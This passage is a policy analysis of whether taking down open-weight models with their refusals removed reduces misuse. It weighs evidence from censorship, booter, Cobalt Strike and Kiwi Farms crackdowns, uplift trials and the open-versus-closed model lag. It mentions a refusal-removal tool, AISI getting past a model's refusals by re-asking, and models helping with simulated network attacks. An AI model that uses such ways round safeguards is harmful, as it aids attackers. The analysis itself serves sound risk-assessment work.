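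Repackagers are also fairly easy to replace, because compressing a model doesn't take much skill. Free software can do it, and Hugging Face offers a service that does it too. The largest account has so much of the market because it fulfils requests quickly and readily, and another account could take over those requests. Something similar seems to have happened before. Sokhansanj mentions an earlier repackager, once among the most popular on Hugging Face, who had recently become less active, but the supply of modified models kept growing. However, nobody forced that person out, and others had time to fill the gap gradually.

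After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest repackager's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face, including 936 copies of modified models, or 11 per cent of the total. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face banned the account or its owner closed it. It claims that the copies still exist elsewhere but gives no count, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of the disappearance's effect.

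The loss may be smaller than 936 suggests. An old listing from the account, Triangle104's *Llama*, shows at least five repositories for the same modified Llama model that differ only in how much the account had compressed it. Users therefore lost fewer distinct models than files. Several copies in the listing had 12 to 157 recent downloads each, which is few for Hugging Face. Most of the derivatives the account compressed belonged to other people, and anyone can compress them again unless they are gone too.

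To measure the effect of the account's disappearance, researchers could check how many of the models behind the 936 entries that 10a Labs recorded are still available in compressed form from other accounts. They could then compare any rise in downloads of those alternatives with the vanished account's earlier downloads. The shortfall would be a first estimate of how many downloads the disappearance prevented. It would not show how many people gave up, because some would have turned to another site.

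They would have had plenty of choice. Lin and colleagues found 33 per cent of the models they had identified on Hugging Face on at least one of five other hubs. These hubs often import models from Hugging Face to enlarge their own collections, so users don't have to organise the copying, as they did when they saved more than 5,000 banned image models, according to 404 Media. Two of the five hubs promised to improve their services when the researchers told them about the findings, so cooperation between hubs is possible but far from complete.

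Ollama's registry may be a better place to deter casual users. Removing one family of models from it would affect the source that up to 30 per cent of the known applications depend on. Developers could point their programs to files on Hugging Face instead, but a newcomer following old instructions would get an error message.

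## What do other crackdowns show about people with no legal substitute?

The film pirates whom Danaher and colleagues followed could turn to Netflix. Some may have stopped pirating because they had something else to watch, and others because they had never cared much, but the piracy data can't distinguish between these groups. Most people who want a model that refuses nothing have no legal substitute.

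The same was true of Chinese students cut off from foreign news, customers of websites that sell cyberattacks, criminals with a pirated hacking tool, and members of a harassment forum. These groups are listed roughly from least to most determined.

### Students who did not want blocked news

The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites and censors domestic ones, so readers in China have no uncensored domestic source for the missing stories. The block is fairly easy to get around. When the experiment described here began, more than a dozen tools could do it, priced from free to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated them. Yet according to an older estimate, only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one.

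Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people would read blocked news if getting it took almost no effort. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and excluded 331 who already paid for a tool to get around the blocks. They randomly gave 963 of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically. The other 513 got no subscription.

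Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. In a 2018 manuscript of the study, Chen and Yang report that nearly half of these students never used the tool and that almost none of the rest spent time on blocked news sites.

Fear probably doesn't explain this. The students knew that the tool logged their browsing, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it at least once to look at pornography. (These shares presumably cover only the students who switched the tool on.)

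Chen and Yang also tried to raise demand among 650 of the students with access. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked news sites. For another two they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students read more foreign news and kept doing so after the payments stopped. By the end, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying to keep their access. Such small rewards would hardly have overcome a real fear of punishment, so the students had more likely underestimated how much they would value foreign news.

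The experiment isolates the effect of weak motivation better than the piracy studies do. Most students ignored foreign news, even though they had no close substitute for it, because they had little interest in it to begin with. Someone mildly curious about a modified model may likewise give up when it disappears, even if no lawful model does what it did.

Chen and Yang removed an obstacle that students had lived with for years, whereas a takedown adds one. People may react differently when they lose something they already use. The manuscript cites research by Hobbs and Roberts showing that China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014 led many users to get tools for bypassing censorship and then to visit other blocked sites for the first time. If a hub removed a model that thousands of people used every week, some of them might learn to use archives or torrents, and would find other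 removed models there.

Chen and Yang also did not test friction on determined people. About 18 per cent of their participants were already paying to get round the block, and they excluded these people from the random assignment. Similarly determined people are the main concern for the most hazardous weights.

Four months of mild encouragement through the newsletters and quizzes produced a lasting rise in demand. News coverage of a banned model could have a similar effect by telling people that it exists and what it can do.

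Information spread only slowly between students. If one student actively read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Model weights might spread more easily among people who want them, since one person can copy the whole file from another without understanding or remembering anything.

### Customers who paid for attacks

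A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. For $10 to $20 a month, a customer can enter a target's address and the booter will flood it with traffic to knock it offline. Typical customers include gamers who want to get rid of an opponent and teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam. They want something specific, unlike most of the Beijing students, but have little technical skill.

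Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured these attacks with decoy servers. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the return address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys imitate such servers and record the victim's address. The researchers fitted a model to the weekly number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, which in simplified form is

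ln(expected attacks in week *t*) = trend<sub>t</sub> + season<sub>t</sub> + *b* · *I*<sub>t</sub>

*I*<sub>t</sub> is 1 during the weeks affected by a police action and 0 in all others. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domain names, which took seven booters offline. For the next ten weeks, *b* was −0.393. Since e<sup>−0.393</sup> is about 0.68, attacks were 32 per cent below the number expected from trend and season.

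*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to study a larger campaign, in which police seized 49 domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, a very large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
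| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | no clear effect | – |

The longest-lasting effect came after booters became harder to find. Hack Forums, a large forum, had a section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The owner closed that section after a call from an FBI agent, but the booters stayed online. A replacement forum opened a few months later but attracted only about 800 members.

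A 32 per cent fall in attacks lasting ten weeks prevents about three normal weeks' worth of attacks, or roughly 6 per cent of a year's total. The Webstresser takedown prevented less than one week's worth. Reductions like these help when every incident does some harm, as they would with sexual deepfakes, but they help much less against someone who needs to succeed only once and can wait ten weeks.

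The figures probably overstate the effect of police action a little, because Collier and colleagues looked for dips in the data and then matched them to events. That makes it easy to credit an action with a fall that had another cause. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned under a new name. Collier and colleagues note that this study found a smaller fall than theirs did, possibly because it didn't account for seasonal patterns.

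Vu and colleagues compared four sets of attack records to estimate the effect of the December 2022 seizures. They report that attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but converting their coefficients as above gives a range of 13 to 43 per cent. The two larger estimates come from decoy servers, which produce noisy data. Attacks also often fall around Christmas, and in two of the four datasets they had fallen significantly the previous December, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit. They describe the recovery as about as fast as in 2018, though Collier and colleagues had estimated that the 2018 recovery took ten weeks or more.

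### Which booters and customers came back?

Of the 48 booters that lost their domains in December 2022, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a nearly identical name. In May 2023 police seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. If so, each round leaves a more determined group, and the next round achieves less. The second wave of takedowns was also much smaller than the first, which could explain part of the difference in effect. If a hub repeatedly removed modified models, occasional uploaders might likewise give up while the few prolific ones remained.

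The returning booters lost most of their customers, with visits to their new addresses 80 to 90 per cent lower than visits to the old ones. Attacks still recovered within weeks, so other suppliers or methods must have filled the gap. The two biggest booters, which carried out more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and small new ones opened.

Download counts from model hubs can overstate how well a ban works. If a banned account's new page had 85 per cent fewer downloads than the account had before, the ban would look very effective, even if people were getting the same models elsewhere.

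Some customers made little effort to adapt. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited a seized site visited only one. Those visitors may still have found a working booter elsewhere, because the researchers saw traffic only to sites under police control. A few customers' programs kept sending orders to seized booters for months. Only about 2 per cent of visits came through a VPN or other public relay, and none came through Tor, whereas the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay had at least shown signs of turning to VPNs.

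### Warnings and fake booters

The cheapest measure, which cost a few thousand pounds, was aimed at people just starting to look for a booter. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, warning young users that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising, stayed flat until August, while attacks on American targets grew even faster than before.

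Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts kept new users out of the market by correcting a common belief that using a booter was effectively legal. The comparison was not randomised, and it uses victim counts by country, which assumes that attackers usually live in the same country as their targets. Similar adverts in other European countries later had mixed results.

Such a warning would work better for some hazardous weights than for others. Many people who search for a tool to make sexual images of a classmate may not know they could be committing a crime. Downloading a general language model without refusals is usually legal, so there would be much less legal risk to cite in a truthful advert.

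The agency later set up fake booters, which recorded who registered and then warned them about the law. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in the two months around the December 2022 seizures, but interest faded after about a week. On Hack Forums, some users began warning each other that any booter might be a police trap. In Roberts's terms, this tactic uses fear as well as friction, and its effect could outlast a takedown because it makes people distrust suppliers still online.

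Customers need a working booter for every attack, so booters are most comparable to websites that run modified models for paying users, not to downloaded weights. Taking down such a website would also interrupt people who depend on it, and other suppliers could replace it within weeks.

### Criminals with a pirated hacking tool

Companies hire security teams to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. Many of these teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that lets them control computers they have broken into. Criminals use pirated copies, mostly of older versions, to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These criminals are professionals who earn money from the tool, so they have the skill and a strong reason to persist.

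In March 2025 Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. Since 2023 it had worked with Microsoft and an association of healthcare organisations to find the servers and web addresses behind these copies, and together they had seized more than 200 malicious domains. In July 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them, or 86 per cent.

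If criminals have lost most of their access to the tool, this is the best evidence here that friction can work against capable people. But the 80 per cent figure comes from Fortra, which has a commercial interest in showing that its product is under control. Fortra does not say how many copies there were at the start or how it counted them.

Even an accurate count might not mean that fewer criminals were using the program. The average number of pirated copies online at any moment is

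copies online = new copies per week × average weeks online

Faster takedowns can reduce the number of servers defenders see even if no criminals give up. If criminals set up 100 servers a week and each stays online for five weeks, defenders would see about 500 at a time. If faster takedowns cut the time online to one week, they would see about 100, a fall of 80 per cent, with criminals still setting up 100 a week. Fortra reports that copies now stay online for less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide, but it doesn't give the earlier figures. Faster removal would still be useful, because it gives each attacker less time to do damage.

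A second problem is that defenders can count only the copies they can see. A Cobalt Strike server has to communicate over the internet with the computers it controls, so investigators can search for it. A model can run on a private computer without a connection, so a person could use it to plan an attack or make thousands of images and an internet scan would not find it. If the hub that supplied the file deleted its copy, the number of visible copies would fall while the number in use stayed the same.

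Criminals can also switch to another tool. Suppose 1,000 of them used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, 800 stopped, and 600 of those moved to a different program. Their use of Cobalt Strike would fall by 80 per cent, but the number of active attackers would fall by only 20 per cent. Fortra gives no figures for other programs. An independent count of servers running Cobalt Strike and its main rivals, before and after the campaign, would show how much of the fall was displacement. For weights, the equivalent would be to count use of all models with similar abilities, not just the one a hub removed.

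Unlike most of the police actions against booters, Fortra's campaign continued after one large operation. The company and its partners automated much of the work, kept sending notices until hosting companies removed a copy, and watched those sites in case it came back. Fortra also continues to make the program harder to pirate. Similar persistence might keep modified models off the best-known hubs and hosted services.

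### A forum that would not stay offline

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender or disabled people. Some of its targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a transgender activist had committed murders, and the police raided her home in response. She started a campaign on Twitter to make technology companies drop the forum.

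The most important of these was Cloudflare, which protects websites from denial-of-service attacks. It first replied that it did not want to police content without a court order. On 3 September it dropped the forum anyway, citing an immediate threat to life. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. Other protection firms, a domain provider and several large networks that carry internet traffic between countries also acted against the forum.

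In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) tracked the campaign's effects using a complete copy of the forum's 10.1 million public posts, along with Telegram messages and estimates of web traffic. The campaign at first drew attention to the forum, with searches rising sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision and visits roughly doubling the next day. The forum then went completely offline for about a week from 18 September and for another week in late October.

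While the forum was down, many of its members moved to its Telegram channels, and they returned when it came back. At times in October and November, forum posts and Telegram messages together outnumbered the forum's posts before the campaign. Vu and colleagues found no significant rise in activity on the forum's main rival. Members apparently wanted to stay with the same people, so another forum with similar content was a poor substitute.

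By the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. The 5,159 most active members had written 80 per cent of all posts. Vu and colleagues report that about half of these core members stayed, compared with 13 per cent of casual ones. This seems to be a clear case of friction removing casual users and leaving determined ones.

The contrast is probably exaggerated. The 52,430 casual members include everyone who had posted on the forum since it began in 2013, as readers can check by adding the groups together. Many of them must have stopped posting years before the campaign, yet the study counts them among the 87 per cent who left. A fairer comparison would include only people who had posted in the few months before September 2022.

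The fall in posts came mostly from people leaving, since the members who stayed were nearly as active as before. Core members went from about 3.5 posts a day to about 3, and the remaining casual members hardly changed. About 1,500 newcomers also joined, and for the first few weeks their posts scored about twice as high as usual on automated measures of toxicity. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether halving the posts also reduced the number of victims.

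The campaigners lost interest, but the forum's owner kept working to restore it. The campaign peaked on 25 August, when about 600 people wrote nearly 900 tweets. A few weeks later there were fewer than 100 a day, and soon almost none. The activist declared the forum dead and moved on to another campaign. Meanwhile the owner changed suppliers repeatedly, built his own protection against attacks and moved the site to a hosting company he had founded. It was stable again from the end of October, apart from short interruptions. He faced more attacks in 2023, and from May to July the forum ran mainly on the dark web, which people reach through Tor.

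Even committed companies struggled to sustain action against the forum. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek firm that issues security certificates, announced that it would revoke the certificates for the forum's dark-web site. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other organisation issued certificates for dark-web sites.

Vu and colleagues conclude that such a campaign is unlikely to work unless it stops the people who maintain the site, through arrest, a court order or some other deterrent. One skilled and stubborn owner kept the forum available to thousands of members who could not have rebuilt it. The developer of the tool that removes models' refusals could likewise keep it available to users who could not build it themselves.

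But a forum is more fragile than a set of weights. It needs a working server every day, and its members have to be able to find each other there. If its owner had gone to prison, the forum might well have shut down.

### Did the effects outlast the pressure?

The effects of these crackdowns mostly did not last. Attacks by booters recovered three to 13 weeks after a single action, and the British figures began to rise again about two months after the warning adverts ended. Only the effect on Cobalt Strike reportedly lasted two years, and the takedowns continued throughout that time. The Chinese government's censorship is also permanent, and it works on most people partly because they don't know what they are missing.

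Kiwi Farms is a partial exception. Its activity was still about half its previous level in December, three months after the campaigners had lost interest. The data end too soon to show whether the casual members came back.

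## Is access to the weights what a dangerous actor lacks?

Keeping someone away from a model prevents harm only if he would have succeeded with it and would fail without it. Someone who never finds the file may still reach his goal with a textbook, a search engine or another model. The earlier example with 10,050 seekers left out this possibility. How much the model would help him depends on what he already has and what else he needs, such as hardware, expertise, materials and secrecy.

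### RAND's five levels of attacker

The five-step scale that Zhang summarises first appeared in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examined how AI companies could protect their models from thieves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The first three columns of this table condense those definitions, and the last two are inferences about what weights would add.

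| Level | Comparable operation | Examples | What a download could add | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security experience, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Advice and working code | Expertise to check the answers, hardware, materials |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | Faster work, help outside their speciality | Hardware for the largest models, materials |
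| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Extra labour, privacy | For weapons, scientists, materials and secrecy |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many intelligence agencies | Speed, if they have no equal model | Little |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | The top priorities of the most capable states | Perhaps a few months' head start | Very little |

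The scale classifies each operation by effort as well as skill, so a capable hacker group counts as level two while it runs a low-priority attack. The scale also measures the ability to steal a model, which may differ greatly from the ability to do harm with it. A criminal group that can break into an AI company may have nobody who can work in a laboratory, and a trained biologist may know nothing about computer security.

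According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model without restrictions. Developers of open-weight models normally publish the architecture too, but computing power can be a serious obstacle. In early 2025, Llama 3.1 405B required $200,000 worth of processors, 20 times the level-two budget. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3 as too large to run locally in practice. An amateur would have to rent computers or pay for a hosted service.

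### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial of how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and as many attempts as they liked.

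Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. At the rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without it (p = 0.059), and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step.

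After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

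These ratios give a rough value for keeping novices away from AI. If a model makes success *r* times as likely, then taking it away averts this share of the successes that people would have had with it:

share averted = 1 − 1/*r*

The share is 24 per cent at *r* = 1.32 and 57 per cent at the top of the interval. At the bottom of the interval, taking the model away would increase the number of successes. The central estimate is small in absolute terms. With 6.6 per cent of novices succeeding without AI, it means about two extra successes per 100 who try.

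Even the 24 per cent is too high an estimate of a takedown's effect, because the control group had no language model at all. After a takedown, someone who can't find one model will usually use another.

In some respects, the trial probably overstates what a real amateur could achieve. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so participants didn't have to carry a whole project through, and they had no need to hide what they were doing. Other conditions were harder than in real life. Participants could not ask other people for help or study between sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a persistent amateur can carry on for years.

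A bigger reservation is that the models in the trial are no longer the newest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models available when the trial began, scores 147.3. GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks, scores 150.0. Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and general ability is not the same as laboratory skill. Still, a novice can now download a model that is probably at least as capable as those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

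How much newer models help novices depends on why the older ones helped so little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models beat its PhD-level baseline by up to 60 per cent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. If hand skills are the main obstacle, better answers will not help much. But the models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

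Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. If so, a team with a trained scientist gains more from the weights than the people whom friction deters most easily.

### Hacking with open-weight models

A hacker needs no laboratory, so a model can do much more of the work. AISI tests this by letting models attack simulated computer networks. One test has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

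A long run of this test cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, at the prices their developers charged. RAND's level-one budget of $1,000 would therefore buy about 21 runs with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The attacker would not need to own suitable hardware or find a version with its refusals removed. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks either, in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart.

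For cyberattacks, a capable model may give an amateur most of what he lacks. But he would be stuck when the model stalled at step 11, while a professional might solve that step himself and let the model continue. The test networks also had no defenders watching for intruders, so an amateur would probably do worse against a well-protected company. The growth in malicious applications on GitHub doesn't show whether a model is enough for an amateur, since the makers of those applications can already program.

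A criminal group that can afford the hardware may want the weights mainly for privacy. Even if a closed model would give the same help, the group may not want an American company to have a record of its questions.

### Capable adversaries and near-equal models

States and the best-funded criminal groups may well have copies of any weights that were ever public. RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies of a model once its developer has published it.

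If a company never published the weights, a state may be able to steal them. RAND listed 38 attack methods that could help a thief reach a model's weights and judged eight of them feasible only for attackers at levels four and five. It noted that by 2024 at least one model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of their time. A rich state could also train an equivalent model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which are well over the level-four budget but a fraction of the level-five budget.

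Deleting a model hardly affects a capable adversary if a near-equal open-weight model already exists, because switching to a slightly worse model is often the easiest option. When Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 had been available for almost two months. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone who could not get Kimi K2.5 would have lost very little general ability by using DeepSeek-V3.2.

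Removal matters more when no equally capable model is freely available, as when someone leaks the weights of a leading closed model. Whoever took the weights will still have them, but prompt removal could keep them from other groups until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

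AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on the simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it involved fewer tests. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, came from comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

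More recent figures differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed models reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers are making their models harder to distil.

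Raschka's figures also give an idea of what removing an open-weight model could achieve. If every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro disappeared and Ergo were the best remaining substitute, users of open weights would be set back 84 days. In practice, many users would keep their copies, and another developer might publish an equal model within the 84 days.

The average lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to how soon they will match a sudden advance. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will catch up with them. In its analysis of how useful open models are, RedMonk argues that raw capability matters less than whether a model is good enough for practical work. The same reasoning applies to harm. Removing a model could matter a great deal if it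 is the only one that can help with a certain attack, even if it is only weeks ahead, but achieves little if a model months behind it can also help.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* had already warned that open-weight releases can lower the barrier to misuse for such actors. If they are right, capable adversaries do not already have everything they need.

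Anthropic's statement does not show that a takedown would work against these adversaries. Mythos 5 is a closed model, so for now they would have to steal its weights or get around its safeguards. If open-weight models lag behind it in hacking by the same four to seven months, a comparable one would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Well-resourced groups would then be among those best able to download it on the first day, before any hub decided to remove it.

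### Weights as one step in a chain

An attack usually requires several things to go right. Suppose that someone must first get the weights, with probability *w*, and then succeed at several further steps with probabilities *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on. His chance of overall success is

*P* = *w* × *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × … × *s*<sub>n</sub>

If friction reduces *w* from 95 to 80 per cent and leaves the other steps alone, overall success falls by

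1 − 0.80/0.95 ≈ 16%

The proportional reduction is the same whatever the chance of completing the other steps. If they have a combined 10 per cent chance of success, the overall chance falls from 9.5 to 8 per cent. If they have a 0.1 per cent chance, it falls from 0.095 to 0.08 per cent. This is a fair point in favour of modest friction, which can reduce an attack's chance of success even if the attack does not depend mainly on the weights.

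But the 16 per cent assumes that the attack is impossible without the weights. If they only make success *r* times as likely, then

*P* = *s* × (*w* × *r* + 1 − *w*)

where *s* is the chance of success without them. With the trial's estimate of 1.32 for *r*, the same friction reduces overall success by slightly less than 4 per cent. With an *r* of 10, as might be true of a much better model, the reduction is about 14 per cent.

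The calculation also allows only one attempt to get the weights. If someone can try again every week without penalty, he will need an average of 1.05 attempts without friction, when each has a 95 per cent chance of success, and 1.25 with friction, when each has an 80 per cent chance. Friction then delays him by less than a day and a half on average. Even with friction, he has a 99 per cent chance of getting the file within three attempts, so his chance of overall success barely changes.

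Retries are not always free. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 10 per cent risk of arrest, which is high for someone looking for a file. His chance of getting the weights before the police catch him is

*w* / (*w* + 0.1 × (1 − *w*))

Friction would reduce this from 99.5 to 97.6 per cent. A few extra attempts add little risk when most attempts succeed, so fear would have a large effect only if the weights were much harder to get or a single failure could expose the actor.

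### What a delay is worth

A delay helps when people use it to make a later attack less likely to work. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. They can find and fix weaknesses in their software and persuade users to install the fixes.

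The benefit depends on how fast they work. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a repair every *H* months, a delay of *d* months reduces the number of targets by

1 − 0.5<sup>*d*/*H*</sup>

Let *H* be the time in which the number of vulnerable machines halves. If *H* is one month, a month's delay halves the number of targets, and a delay of a day and a half reduces it by about 3 per cent. If *H* is a year because many owners never update their machines, a month's delay reduces the number by about 6 per cent. Delay does not reduce the number of targets if no defender has found the weakness.

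In biology, a defence may take years to develop, as in Amodei's example of a weaponised virus. A month's delay would then hardly improve the defence, although it would give the police another month to discover the plot. If someone is planning a single attack and the delay leads to neither a better defence nor an arrest, it may only postpone the attack.

A delay can reduce harms that recur every day, such as the attacks that booters sell, even if nobody's defences improve in the meantime. If a takedown keeps a fraudster from a useful model for ten days, his victims may be spared ten days of more convincing messages.

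An Astral Codex Ten post applies the idea of preparation time to the danger that AI systems themselves might turn against people. It says closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones and argues that, if developers had made the closed models safe, those models could use that time to warn people about dangerous open-weight models and help them prepare. That condition is demanding, since the post also says that nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably pursue what people intend.

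A developer can delay everyone, including a state laboratory, by waiting longer to publish a model's weights, unless somebody steals them first, whereas a takedown has no effect on anyone who already has them. @IT reports that the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally been growing, and that Meta took 96 days with Llama 3.1. The reasons for waiting have shifted from safety checks towards business decisions, but defenders can use the time either way.
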